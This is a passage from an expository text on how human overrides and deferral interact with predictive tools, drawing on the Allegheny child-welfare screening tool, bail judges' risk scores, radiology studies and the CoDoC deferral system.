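The fault was that some database queries returned zero when they should have returned, for example, a count of earlier welfare reports. The tool could therefore score a family with a long history as if it had a short one. The department does not discuss this fault by name, but it reports a plausible cause, which is that programmers had pointed some queries at the tables that hold finalized records instead of the temporary tables that hold the data during a call.

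*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses "shown score" for the number that staff saw and "assessed score" for the number the same model gives with the correct inputs. The two were usually equal or close. The study left out reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals (single reports, each of which may concern several children) on which staff had seen a score and were free to decide.

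Staff investigated 66% of the referrals that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The difference was larger in the middle of the scale, at shown scores of 11 to 15, where staff investigated almost 60% of the referrals whose risk the tool had underestimated and about 30% of the others. They investigated about the same share of the referrals that should have been marked as mandatory whatever score they saw, even when the shown removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations seemed to support these choices. In the 11-to-15 band, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose risk the tool had underestimated, and for 15% of the rest.

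### Whether staff noticed the errors

The results for underestimated families would look much the same if staff had never looked at the score. Those families had more worrying records than the scores staff saw suggested, so a screener who relied on the call and the files would have investigated more of them anyway. The figures are good evidence that staff kept making their own judgments, but much weaker evidence that anyone recognized a particular score as wrong.

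Some staff largely ignored the tool. In a survey six months after the launch, 72% of call screeners said they used it at least occasionally, and only 11% said they always did. As a group, however, the screeners moved toward its advice. They investigated 58% of assessed-mandatory referrals before the launch and 71% after it, while their overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

The comparison between 66% and 57% is fragile. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up by the same researchers with the same main title, reports that only 41 of 10,946 referrals from after the launch had a mistaken mandatory mark. If the 57% is based on about that many cases, its margin of error is roughly 15 points either way, so the true figure could easily be 66%.

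Comparing referrals that had a mistaken mark with those that had a correct one is also the wrong way to detect automation bias. The mistakenly marked referrals were less serious, so staff could be swayed by the mark and still investigate fewer of them. A better test is to compare them with similar referrals that had no mark. After adjusting for the assessed score, the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high when a mistaken mark appeared. Those investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. With so few cases, neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, and they call the finding only a hint of automation bias. Some of the effect may come from the need for a supervisor's approval to drop a marked referral, rather than from trust in the score.

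The follow-up also found that staff investigated underestimated families more often than correctly scored families with the same assessed score, with odds about 1.7 times as high. This is odd, because a score that is too low should not make anyone more worried. The likely explanation is that the errors were not random. The researchers could partly predict how far off a score would be from the family's records, and the underestimated families seem to have been at greater risk than even their assessed scores indicated. Investigators also accepted these families for services more often.

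The assessed score is therefore a poor stand-in for the truth. It is the score the model would have produced if the software had worked, and the model was not especially accurate. Given one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, the model scored the removed child higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An analyst who treated every departure from the assessed score as a human error would count some good decisions as mistakes.

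Whether investigators opened a case is a better test, but it also depends on the agency's judgment. Investigators could not see the tool's score, so it could not have directly influenced their decisions. But they worked for the same department as the screeners and could easily have shared their view of what makes a family dangerous. No one visited the families that staff screened out, which made up about 40% of the underestimated referrals in the 11-to-15 band, and some of those children may have been in danger. The same verification bias affected the breast-screening studies.

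### Why staff could compensate

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main reasons why the wrong scores did so little damage. The fault affected the score calculation but not the underlying files, so staff could still open a family's full history. Many had also learned to read those files before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may not develop the same skill. The tool gave no explanation for its scores, and the researchers are unsure whether one would have helped. With an explanation, staff might have spotted a zero that should have been a seven, or they might have trusted the explanation and stopped opening the files.

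Staff also had information that the fault could not affect. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the report on the tool's second version, say that call screeners had often relied heavily on the allegation itself, which the first version did not use. A missing welfare record could lower the score without changing what the caller had said, so the tool's errors and the staff's were less likely to coincide. The second version, introduced in November 2018, includes the allegation because staff asked for it, and the county says this increased their confidence in the score. The change probably also made disagreement slightly less useful as a warning, since an error in how someone recorded the allegation can now mislead both staff and the tool.

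Timing probably mattered as well. More than 60% of screeners told evaluators that they rarely or never searched the records further after seeing a high score. Some had already searched earlier in the call, so they had seen the evidence before the score could influence them. Others didn't search because the score was already based on those records. Skipping the search is a reasonable way to save time when the software works, but it would have hidden this fault, because screeners could only find the missing history by opening the files.

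### What an override rate would have missed

According to Fogliato and colleagues, the county itself discovered the fault some time after the launch. Screeners had noticed warning signs. Nearly three quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it documented and reviewed overrides of mandatory marks, that managers read monthly quality reports, and that it added a way for staff to report surprising scores. But it admits that its first quality checks were inadequate and that analysts had to find strange values by hand.

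Tracking the override rate takes little effort and doesn't require waiting for outcomes, but it would probably not have revealed a fault in the Allegheny tool. Staff overrode more than a third of mandatory marks in normal use, so a few additional overrides would have been hard to see. Suppose they override 34% of correct marks and 43% of mistaken ones, in line with De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures. If a tenth of all marks became wrong, the overall rate would rise from 34% to 34.9%. Detecting that change with 80% probability would take more than 40,000 marked referrals from before the fault and as many from after it, while the hotline received 15,768 referrals of every kind in 2017.

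A more basic problem is that the fault mostly removed mandatory marks that should have been there. If a screener investigated a family despite a misleadingly low score, there was no mark to override, so the log missed the errors that staff corrected best. Even the second version of the tool makes a recommendation on only 28% of referrals (24% for investigation and 4% against), so staff have nothing to override on the other 72%.

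A better monitor would track how often staff investigate at each shown score, including the lowest. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated around 30% of referrals with the lowest shown scores, but very few with the lowest assessed scores. The difference came from families whose records were missing from the calculation. The county could have seen the 30% rate at the time, but would have needed a reliable baseline to recognize it as too high.

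Staff behavior can also change the disagreement rate. In late 2017, when the hotline was short-staffed and receiving more calls, screeners began sorting reports by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some of the reports they had set aside as not serious turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. The department had no monitoring for this and says it was lucky to catch it. An increase in disagreement during those weeks would have reflected an overloaded hotline, regardless of whether the model was faulty.

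WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, a 2022 Associated Press report, says that Carnegie Mellon University researchers found that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. The department's data for December 2016 to November 2018 include investigators' decisions, so they give some evidence about whether the staff or the scores were right, which the disagreement rate alone cannot show.

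| Tool's rating | Referrals investigated | Referrals turned away | Investigated referrals accepted for services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 61% | 39% | 45% |
| High | 47% | 53% | 41% |
| Medium | 42% | 58% | 37% |
| Low | 31% | 69% | 35% |
| No score | 23% | 77% | 29% |

When staff chose to investigate a low-scoring referral, the family was accepted for services 35% of the time, not far below the 45% for mandatory referrals. Staff were evidently good at identifying low-scoring families that needed attention, although the fault had caused some of those low scores. The table cannot show whether staff were equally good at deciding which high-scoring referrals to reject, because nobody investigated the 39% of mandatory referrals that they turned away.

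Checking the tool's inputs would have been a more direct way to find the fault. For the six yes/no inputs that the fault affected most, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how often zeros appeared in the live system's records and in the recalculated data. A program can run that comparison every night without any human disagreement. By 2019 the county was building automatic alerts for sudden changes in input values. Human disagreement is more useful for problems that nobody has thought to check for.

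### When people see the model's answer first

Overrides are also hard to interpret because the person has already seen the model's answer. Let *d* again be the disagreement rate, and let *a* be the share of disagreements in which the person gives way after seeing the model's answer. If people never move away from a model they already agree with, then:

override rate = *d*(1 − *a*)

With *d* at 22% and staff giving way half the time, the override rate is 11%. If the model deteriorates and *d* rises to 30%, but staff have grown used to the model and give way 65% of the time, the override rate falls slightly, to 10.5%, even though the model has become worse.

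*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) measured something close to this in radiologists. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, following the usual procedure of two readers and a consensus discussion. At least six weeks later, they read the same mammograms again with an AI's scores and marks on the screen. The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it flagged fewer scans than the radiologists did.

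With the AI, the readers missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, so the number they found fell from 307 to 284 out of 379. But they also correctly cleared 326 healthy women instead of 255. Individual readers withdrew 168 alarms and added only six, and 57 of the withdrawn alarms were for women who had cancer. Nearly all the withdrawals were on scans that the reader had first put in the least suspicious category of alarm, so readers deferred to the AI mainly when they had been unsure.

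The radiologists probably agreed with the AI more often when they used it, even though they detected fewer cancers, so a hospital that monitored agreement would have taken these results as a good sign. Without AI, the radiologists flagged 444 women and the AI flagged 276, so they must have disagreed about at least 22% of the women. When they used the AI, the radiologists flagged 352, and that minimum fell to 10%.

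Automation bias may not explain all 39 lost cancers. A radiologist may read the same scan differently the second time, and the study had no group that read the scans twice without AI. But Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite earlier mammography studies in which radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions, both when the AI missed a cancer and when it raised a false alarm. The effect was stronger in less experienced radiologists. This fits the explanation from Allegheny, where many staff had learned to do the job without a score.

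One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with an AI that grades teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience each scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

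The raters objected to 44% of the 26 planted errors and to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Of the 312 ratings on planted errors, only about 11 moved toward the false score. Recording their own answers first seems to have protected the raters' scores more than their ability to spot mistakes did. It also made them less willing to learn from the AI when it was right.

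An objection from one of these raters is only modest evidence against the AI. If one in 20 of the AI's scores were wrong, and raters caught errors and raised false alarms at the rates in the study, only 19% of their objections would be correct. The share may be even lower in practice, because the researchers kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from having raters score first. Fogliato and colleagues say the wider evidence on asking people to decide first is mixed.

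People can also reject a model too readily. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a model's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the advice is better than one's own judgment. People may resist advice for other reasons too. In Loconte, Monaro and colleagues' *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), 373 members of the public judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

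When the AI called an account a lie, participants' answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's verdict on the 100-point scale. When it called an account true, their answers were only 5 points closer to "lie". Participants departed further from the AI when its accusation was more confident, partly because someone who ignores the AI and stays near the middle of the scale will be further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. The departures clearly made the results worse when the AI was accurate. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, and participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the poor AI, participants scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could be chance.

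These participants were laypeople, who are generally no better than chance at detecting lies, so their resistance is weak evidence of how experts would behave. But it does show that people may reject a verdict because it accuses someone, whether or not the verdict is wrong. Overrides could therefore rise just because a model has started making more accusations. An organization that tracks overrides should at least count overridden accusations separately from overridden reassurances.

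### When experts consistently reject the same kind of answer

A model that calculates and predicts correctly can still be a poor guide if it predicts the wrong thing. Developers train a model to predict a recorded outcome, called a label, which may differ from what the experts care about. Experts who keep disagreeing with the model about the same kind of case may be reacting to that difference.

Vaithianathan and colleagues say that high scores on the county's prediction of repeat reports could come from custody disputes, in which relatives call the hotline repeatedly about the same issue. Another call was likely in these cases, so the prediction might well be correct, but another call did not mean that the child was in danger. Screening staff increasingly felt that the high-scoring reports should not be investigated. The county dropped this prediction from the second version and kept only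 the prediction of removal from home.

Staff opinion was one of several reasons. Black children are overrepresented in calls to the hotline, so a model that predicts calls tends to give them higher scores. The developers had also linked the scores to records from the city's main children's hospital, and found that using the repeat-report score alongside the removal score was no better at identifying injured children than using the removal score alone. The hospital data let them test the staff's complaint against something other than the staff's own decisions.

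Staff also disagreed consistently with the tool about older children. Many mandatory referrals that they turned away concerned teenagers with long histories in the welfare system and current allegations that did not look like abuse or neglect. Hospital records supported the tool, showing that these children did face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. The staff may still have been right that a neglect investigation was the wrong response. The department concluded that it should look for ways to direct such children to other kinds of support.

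As a control for the hospital check, the developers tested whether high scores on the second version also went with cancer, which abuse does not cause. Across all children, the link was weak and could have been due to chance. But among children who were not Black, the odds of a hospital visit for cancer were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk referral, slightly above the 1.60 for injuries from abuse. This weakens the hospital check, because for those children the score may partly reflect how ill they were or how often they went to the hospital.

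In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) tried to find such gaps systematically. Removal from home is a narrow label, because many at-risk children can be helped without being taken from their families. If screeners consistently investigate a kind of case even though removal is unlikely, they may be responding to a danger that the label leaves out.

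Usually only one screener decides each case, so there is no second opinion to compare. The researchers trained a model to predict the screeners' decisions, then estimated how much each confident prediction depended on each screener's past decisions. They inferred that screeners in general would agree with a prediction if it depended on many of them, since one that depended on only one or two people might just reflect their habits. They then trained a new risk model on the screeners' decisions in the cases where they inferred agreement, and on recorded outcomes in the rest. Screeners treated some cases as high risk that a model trained on removals did not, and the new model identified such cases more precisely.

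The new model is an improvement only if the screeners were right. The researchers acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a prejudice, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. They suggest checking whether learning from the experts would change how often the model selects people from different demographic groups, but they do not consider the check conclusive. In a small example of the problem from EduPanel, a biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI correctly flagged the mistake, but all 12 human raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it.

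## Bail judges who override a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in an American city who saw a risk score for each defendant and could overrule it. About 90% of them made worse decisions than they would have by following the score alone. Allegheny's child-welfare staff often had good reasons to depart from their tool's score, but most of these judges apparently did not. The study is the strongest field evidence that experts who disagree with a model may mostly be making mistakes.

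The court is in a large mid-Atlantic city, and the data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Under the law, judges should release most people and consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. A simple points system assigns points for facts such as age and earlier convictions and uses them to give two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. It recommends detention only for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

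Judges also see a report with details that aren't used in the score, such as a full description of the charges and whether the defendant is homeless. They generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, court records show whether that person missed a hearing or returned to custody, but if a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done while free. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It resembles verification bias in breast screening.

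Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants:

| Decision | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 70 | 8 |
| Judge releases, algorithm detains | 10 | 4 |
| Judge detains, algorithm releases | 10 | Unknown |
| Both detain | 10 | Unknown |

Of the 80 people the judge released, 12 committed misconduct, or 15%. The algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the ten people in the third row would have committed misconduct, to 22.5%, if all of them would have. The records are therefore consistent with the algorithm doing much better than the judge or much worse.

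*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem with small loans, where rejected applicants leave no repayment record. In the bail data, judges detained about 10% of all defendants against the algorithm's advice. If Angelova and colleagues had relied only on best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

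### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may also override the algorithm just because she is stricter or more lenient, while agreeing with it about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, the comparison has three steps:

1. Rank defendants by risk score and find the cutoff that would release the 85% with the lowest scores.
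2. Estimate what share of that group would commit misconduct if a judge released all of them.
3. Subtract this estimate from the actual misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released.

In symbols, for a judge *j*:

Δ*j* = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means the judge is worse than the algorithm at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

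The second step requires the missing outcomes. To estimate them, the researchers relied on the fact that the court assigns cases almost at random among judges who work the same kind of shift. These judges therefore see a similar mix of defendants, but some release nearly everyone below a given cutoff, so almost no outcomes are missing for those defendants. For each cutoff, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

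The method assumes that case assignment is as good as random, that the line is accurate at a 100% release rate, and that judges care only about misconduct. It doesn't assume that judges are equally skilled. The comparison with the algorithm seems to depend little on the line. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and used best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

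On average, the misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. The algorithm did better than 90% of the judges and worse than the other 10%. The researchers estimated that 69% of all the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random.

The comparison with a lottery is less certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be below half. It also implies that the misconduct rate would have been surprisingly lower for detained defendants than for those released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants was 14.7%, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. But if the overall rate was 15.7%, one standard error higher,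 the rate for detained defendants would have been about 15%, and the judges would have been choosing roughly at random.

The judges compare even less well with a better model. The points system is deliberately simple, and when the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%.

### What the better judges do differently

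Luck alone does not explain the differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they adjusted for statistical noise.

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups to study what the better judges did. The high-skill group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it is broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm. As a group, these judges still beat the algorithm by 1.5 points, while the low-skill group did 3.5 points worse than the algorithm.

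The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. They had similar experience and political affiliations. Only a background in law enforcement clearly predicted skill, and judges who had one were less likely to be in the high-skill group. The researchers tested several characteristics on only 62 judges, so this association could be a coincidence.

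The groups seem to differ in how they used information outside the score. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used, then estimated how well the judges would have done if they had always decided as the model predicted. High-skill judges did better than this estimate, so their departures from their usual pattern contained useful information. Low-skill judges did worse, and would have made better decisions by following their usual pattern more consistently, even without the algorithm.

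Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed warning signs such as a threat to the community, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the low-skill group gave more weight to race, while the high-skill group gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money.

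High-skill judges also more often required drug treatment or supervision as a condition of release, while low-skill judges more often required money. Treatment and supervision may prevent some misconduct, so part of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from helping defendants stay out of trouble rather than from knowing who was risky.

### Whose override it is

An override is better evidence against a model when it comes from a judge whose past overrides have turned out well. Skilled and unskilled judges override about equally often, so a court that only counts overrides will mostly be counting those of judges who do worse than the algorithm. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found more generally that judges follow different rules from one another and reach different outcomes in similar cases.

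The court would need long records to identify the judges whose overrides it should trust. The judges in this study averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still found most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to measure their performance reliably.

A sudden rise in disagreement can also come entirely from a change in people's behavior, as with Allegheny's overloaded hotline. The researchers looked at how judges ruled after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the additional detentions were mainly of people the algorithm rated as low risk, and misconduct among those released hardly fell.

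### Judges with other aims

A judge who releases a risky defendant so that the defendant can keep his job may be deliberately accepting the risk rather than misjudging it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing which outcome to predict is itself a value judgment, and notes that judges with risk scores still consider factors other than the risk of reoffending. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* reports that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge might feel safer releasing someone when she can point to the algorithm's advice if something goes wrong. Her decision to follow or override a recommendation would then be weaker evidence of what she believes.

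Angelova and colleagues tested whether other aims could explain why judges did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in each group. The more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so a concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the others' poor results. These tests make other aims an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but they can't rule out aims that apply to all these groups, such as protecting people's jobs.

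The study also counts defendants as detained if they could not pay bail. Some "overrides" may therefore be cases in which a judge meant to release someone but set bail too high, misjudging the defendant's ability to pay rather than his risk.

The objection would be much stronger for sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several goals at once. A judge who departs from a risk score when sentencing can be right about the defendant's risk, right to give weight to another goal, or both.

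### Results from other courts

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes earlier work in which judges released defendants with a predicted crime risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on those at highest risk. Both results fit the finding that many judges rank defendants poorly.

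A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to favor the judge over the risk score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw whether the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known risk score, recommended requiring cash bail. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 30% of cases. Seeing it reduced disagreement to about 25% but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because they would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

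However, this trial did not compare the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the algorithm called for cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%. Only about 5% of defendants had a new violent offense, so almost any rule that requires bail more often will require it from more people who would not commit one, even if it ranks defendants well by risk. The Wisconsin result is a good reason not to let that algorithm decide alone with its current thresholds, but it is weaker evidence that the judge was better at judging risk. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from another randomized trial of the same instrument, in Utah, so the evidence will soon come from more than one city.

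### Testing whether experts know something the model does not

An expert can be less accurate than a model and still have useful information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this, which checks whether an expert can tell apart cases that the model can't.

Take two emergency patients with identical values for everything the model uses. The doctor admits the first and sends the second home, and only the first turns out to need urgent treatment. If we swap the two decisions, both become wrong. A doctor who knew nothing beyond the model's inputs would have had no way to choose between these patients, so across many such pairs, swaps would remove errors about as often as they added them. The test works as follows:

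1. Match cases into pairs that are identical, or nearly identical, on the model's inputs.
2. For each pair, swap the expert's two judgments with probability one half.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data, and repeat the process many times.
4. Find how often the shuffled judgments do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the expert was probably using something outside the model's inputs.

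Formally, the test tries to reject the hypothesis that the outcome and the expert's judgment are independent once we know the model's inputs.

Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Doctors often use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, to decide who can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to the hospital in that time.

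By this standard, the doctors were right about 55% of patients. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right about 60%, and would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%. Yet the doctors passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed them in two, and made no difference in the rest. If the doctors had known nothing more than the score's inputs, the 44 pairs where a swap made a difference should have split about evenly.

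Doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous and are not part of the score. But being in the hospital may also have affected the outcome. An admitted patient could have an urgent procedure that a discharged patient with the same bleeding never received, which would make the doctor look right in both cases. A different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers counted discharged patients who came back, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

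The test also reveals little about how much the experts know, since the doctors' additional knowledge showed up in fewer than one pair in 20. And it requires the outcomes of both people in a pair, so a court couldn't use it directly on detained defendants.

### Cases that look the same to every model

Identical pairs are easy to find when a model uses nine simple facts, but no two chest X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), therefore look for groups of cases that are *algorithmically indistinguishable*. The cases in such a group may look different, but no model in a chosen class can usefully predict which of them will have the outcome. For a small number α, the definition requires that within the group:

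|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α for every model *f* in the class

Here *X* is the model's input, *Y* is the true outcome, and the covariance measures how far the predictions and outcomes rise and fall together. The method divides all cases into such groups and checks whether the experts' answers track the outcome within each one. If they do, the experts can see something that every model in the class misses. The researchers also proved that if *c* is the covariance between the experts' answers and the outcome, a straight-line prediction from those answers has an average squared error at least 4*c*² − 2α below that of any model in the class.

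One study compared eight leading models from a public competition with three radiologists at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models. But in one group of 148 patients, almost 30% of the total, all eight models said that every patient had the condition, while the radiologists correctly cleared some who did not. The radiologists had only the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the images differently rather than from having more information.

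The published rates imply that 42 of the 148 patients were actually clear, which makes it possible to work out how often each radiologist was right when contradicting all eight models:

| Radiologist | Patients called clear | Actually clear | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Second | 49 | 20 | 41% |
| Third | 15 | 8 | 53% |

Without a radiologist's opinion, each of these patients had a 28% chance of being clear. When a radiologist disagreed with the models, that chance rose to between 41% and 53%, which was a good reason to look again but not to assume that the models were wrong. Accepting the second radiologist's answers would have led to more mistakes in this group than the models made. The answer key was the majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favored the human readers if radiologists tend to make the same mistakes.

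The significance of such a result depends on the class of models. A newer model might separate patients whom these eight could not. In a second experiment, the researchers used a much larger class, all decision trees up to a fixed depth, to predict from photographs whether a team had escaped from a puzzle room. The resulting model was right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of four groups of people. Yet the people's answers still carried information about the outcome in every group of cases that the trees could not separate. The people saw the photographs themselves, while the trees used a list of 33 features, such as the number of people in the picture. The people's answers might have added less to a model that used the photographs directly.

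## Systems that learn when to hand a case to an expert

If radiologists can correct a set of models on some X-rays but not others, a hospital could save their time by showing them only the X-rays they are likely to read better than the models. Learned deferral automates this choice, using past cases with known outcomes to predict whether the model or the expert would be right if they disagreed. No expert sees the cases that the system leaves to the model, so nobody learns whether an expert would have disagreed.

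### When to decline and when to defer

The reject option is older and simpler. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957, in work on character recognition. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining to answer costs *c*. Let *m* now stand for the probability that the model's top answer is right in one particular case. The expected cost of answering is 1 − *m*, so the best rule is:

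decline when *m* < 1 − *c*

If declining costs 0.1, the model should answer only when its top answer is at least 90% likely to be right.

Chow's rule takes no account of who handles the declined cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let the cost of deferring depend on the expert. If *h* is the probability that the expert is right about this case, deferring has an expected cost of 1 − *h*, and the best rule becomes:

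defer when *h* > *m*

If the expert is equally reliable on every case, this rule becomes Chow's rule, with 1 − *c* equal to the expert's accuracy. A hospital can also add a penalty for using the expert's time, so that the system hands over a case only when *h* exceeds *m* by at least that penalty.

The rule works only if the system has good estimates of both the model's and the expert's accuracy. If the model is right in 80% of a group of cases and the expert in 70%, the model should answer. But if the system wrongly puts the expert's accuracy at 90%, it will defer, and every 100 such cases will produce 30 errors instead of 20. The same mistake would do no harm if the model were right only 55% of the time, because deferring would then be the better choice. Errors in the estimates therefore matter most when the expert and the model are about equally good.

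### What CoDoC does

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC, from researchers at Google and DeepMind. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022), a preprint that Nature Medicine published the following year, describes how it works. CoDoC works with the output of an existing diagnostic AI and doesn't use the medical images. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. A hospital can therefore use it with a commercial product that nobody is allowed to modify.

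CoDoC calculates, for each score *s*, how much better the results would be if the clinician decided instead of the AI:

advantage(*s*) = λ[*h*₁(*s*) − *m*₁(*s*)] + (1 − λ)[*h*₀(*s*) − *m*₀(*s*)]

Among all patients with the disease, *h*₁(*s*) is the share who have score *s* and whom the clinician correctly identifies, and *m*₁(*s*) is the same share for the AI. The terms with a subscript 0 are the equivalent shares for patients without the disease. The hospital sets λ between 0 and 1 according to how much it values finding disease over avoiding false alarms. CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever the advantage is positive.

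When a patient's score is low, the AI classifies the patient as healthy. Deferring to an expert then helps only if the expert catches a disease the AI missed, and hurts only if the expert raises a false alarm. If very few patients with low scores are ill, the losses outweigh the gains and the AI decides alone. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports that CoDoC typically accepts the AI's answer at very low and very high scores and defers in between.

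When the past data include only a few dozen patients with the disease, many different borders for the middle band fit them equally well. CoDoC narrows these to one set by smoothing its estimates across neighboring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets, but it helped in a US dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

### How well it did

The table gives sensitivity and specificity, in percent, at the settings that favored specificity.

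| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| UK mammograms, deferring to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| New York mammograms, deferring to one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
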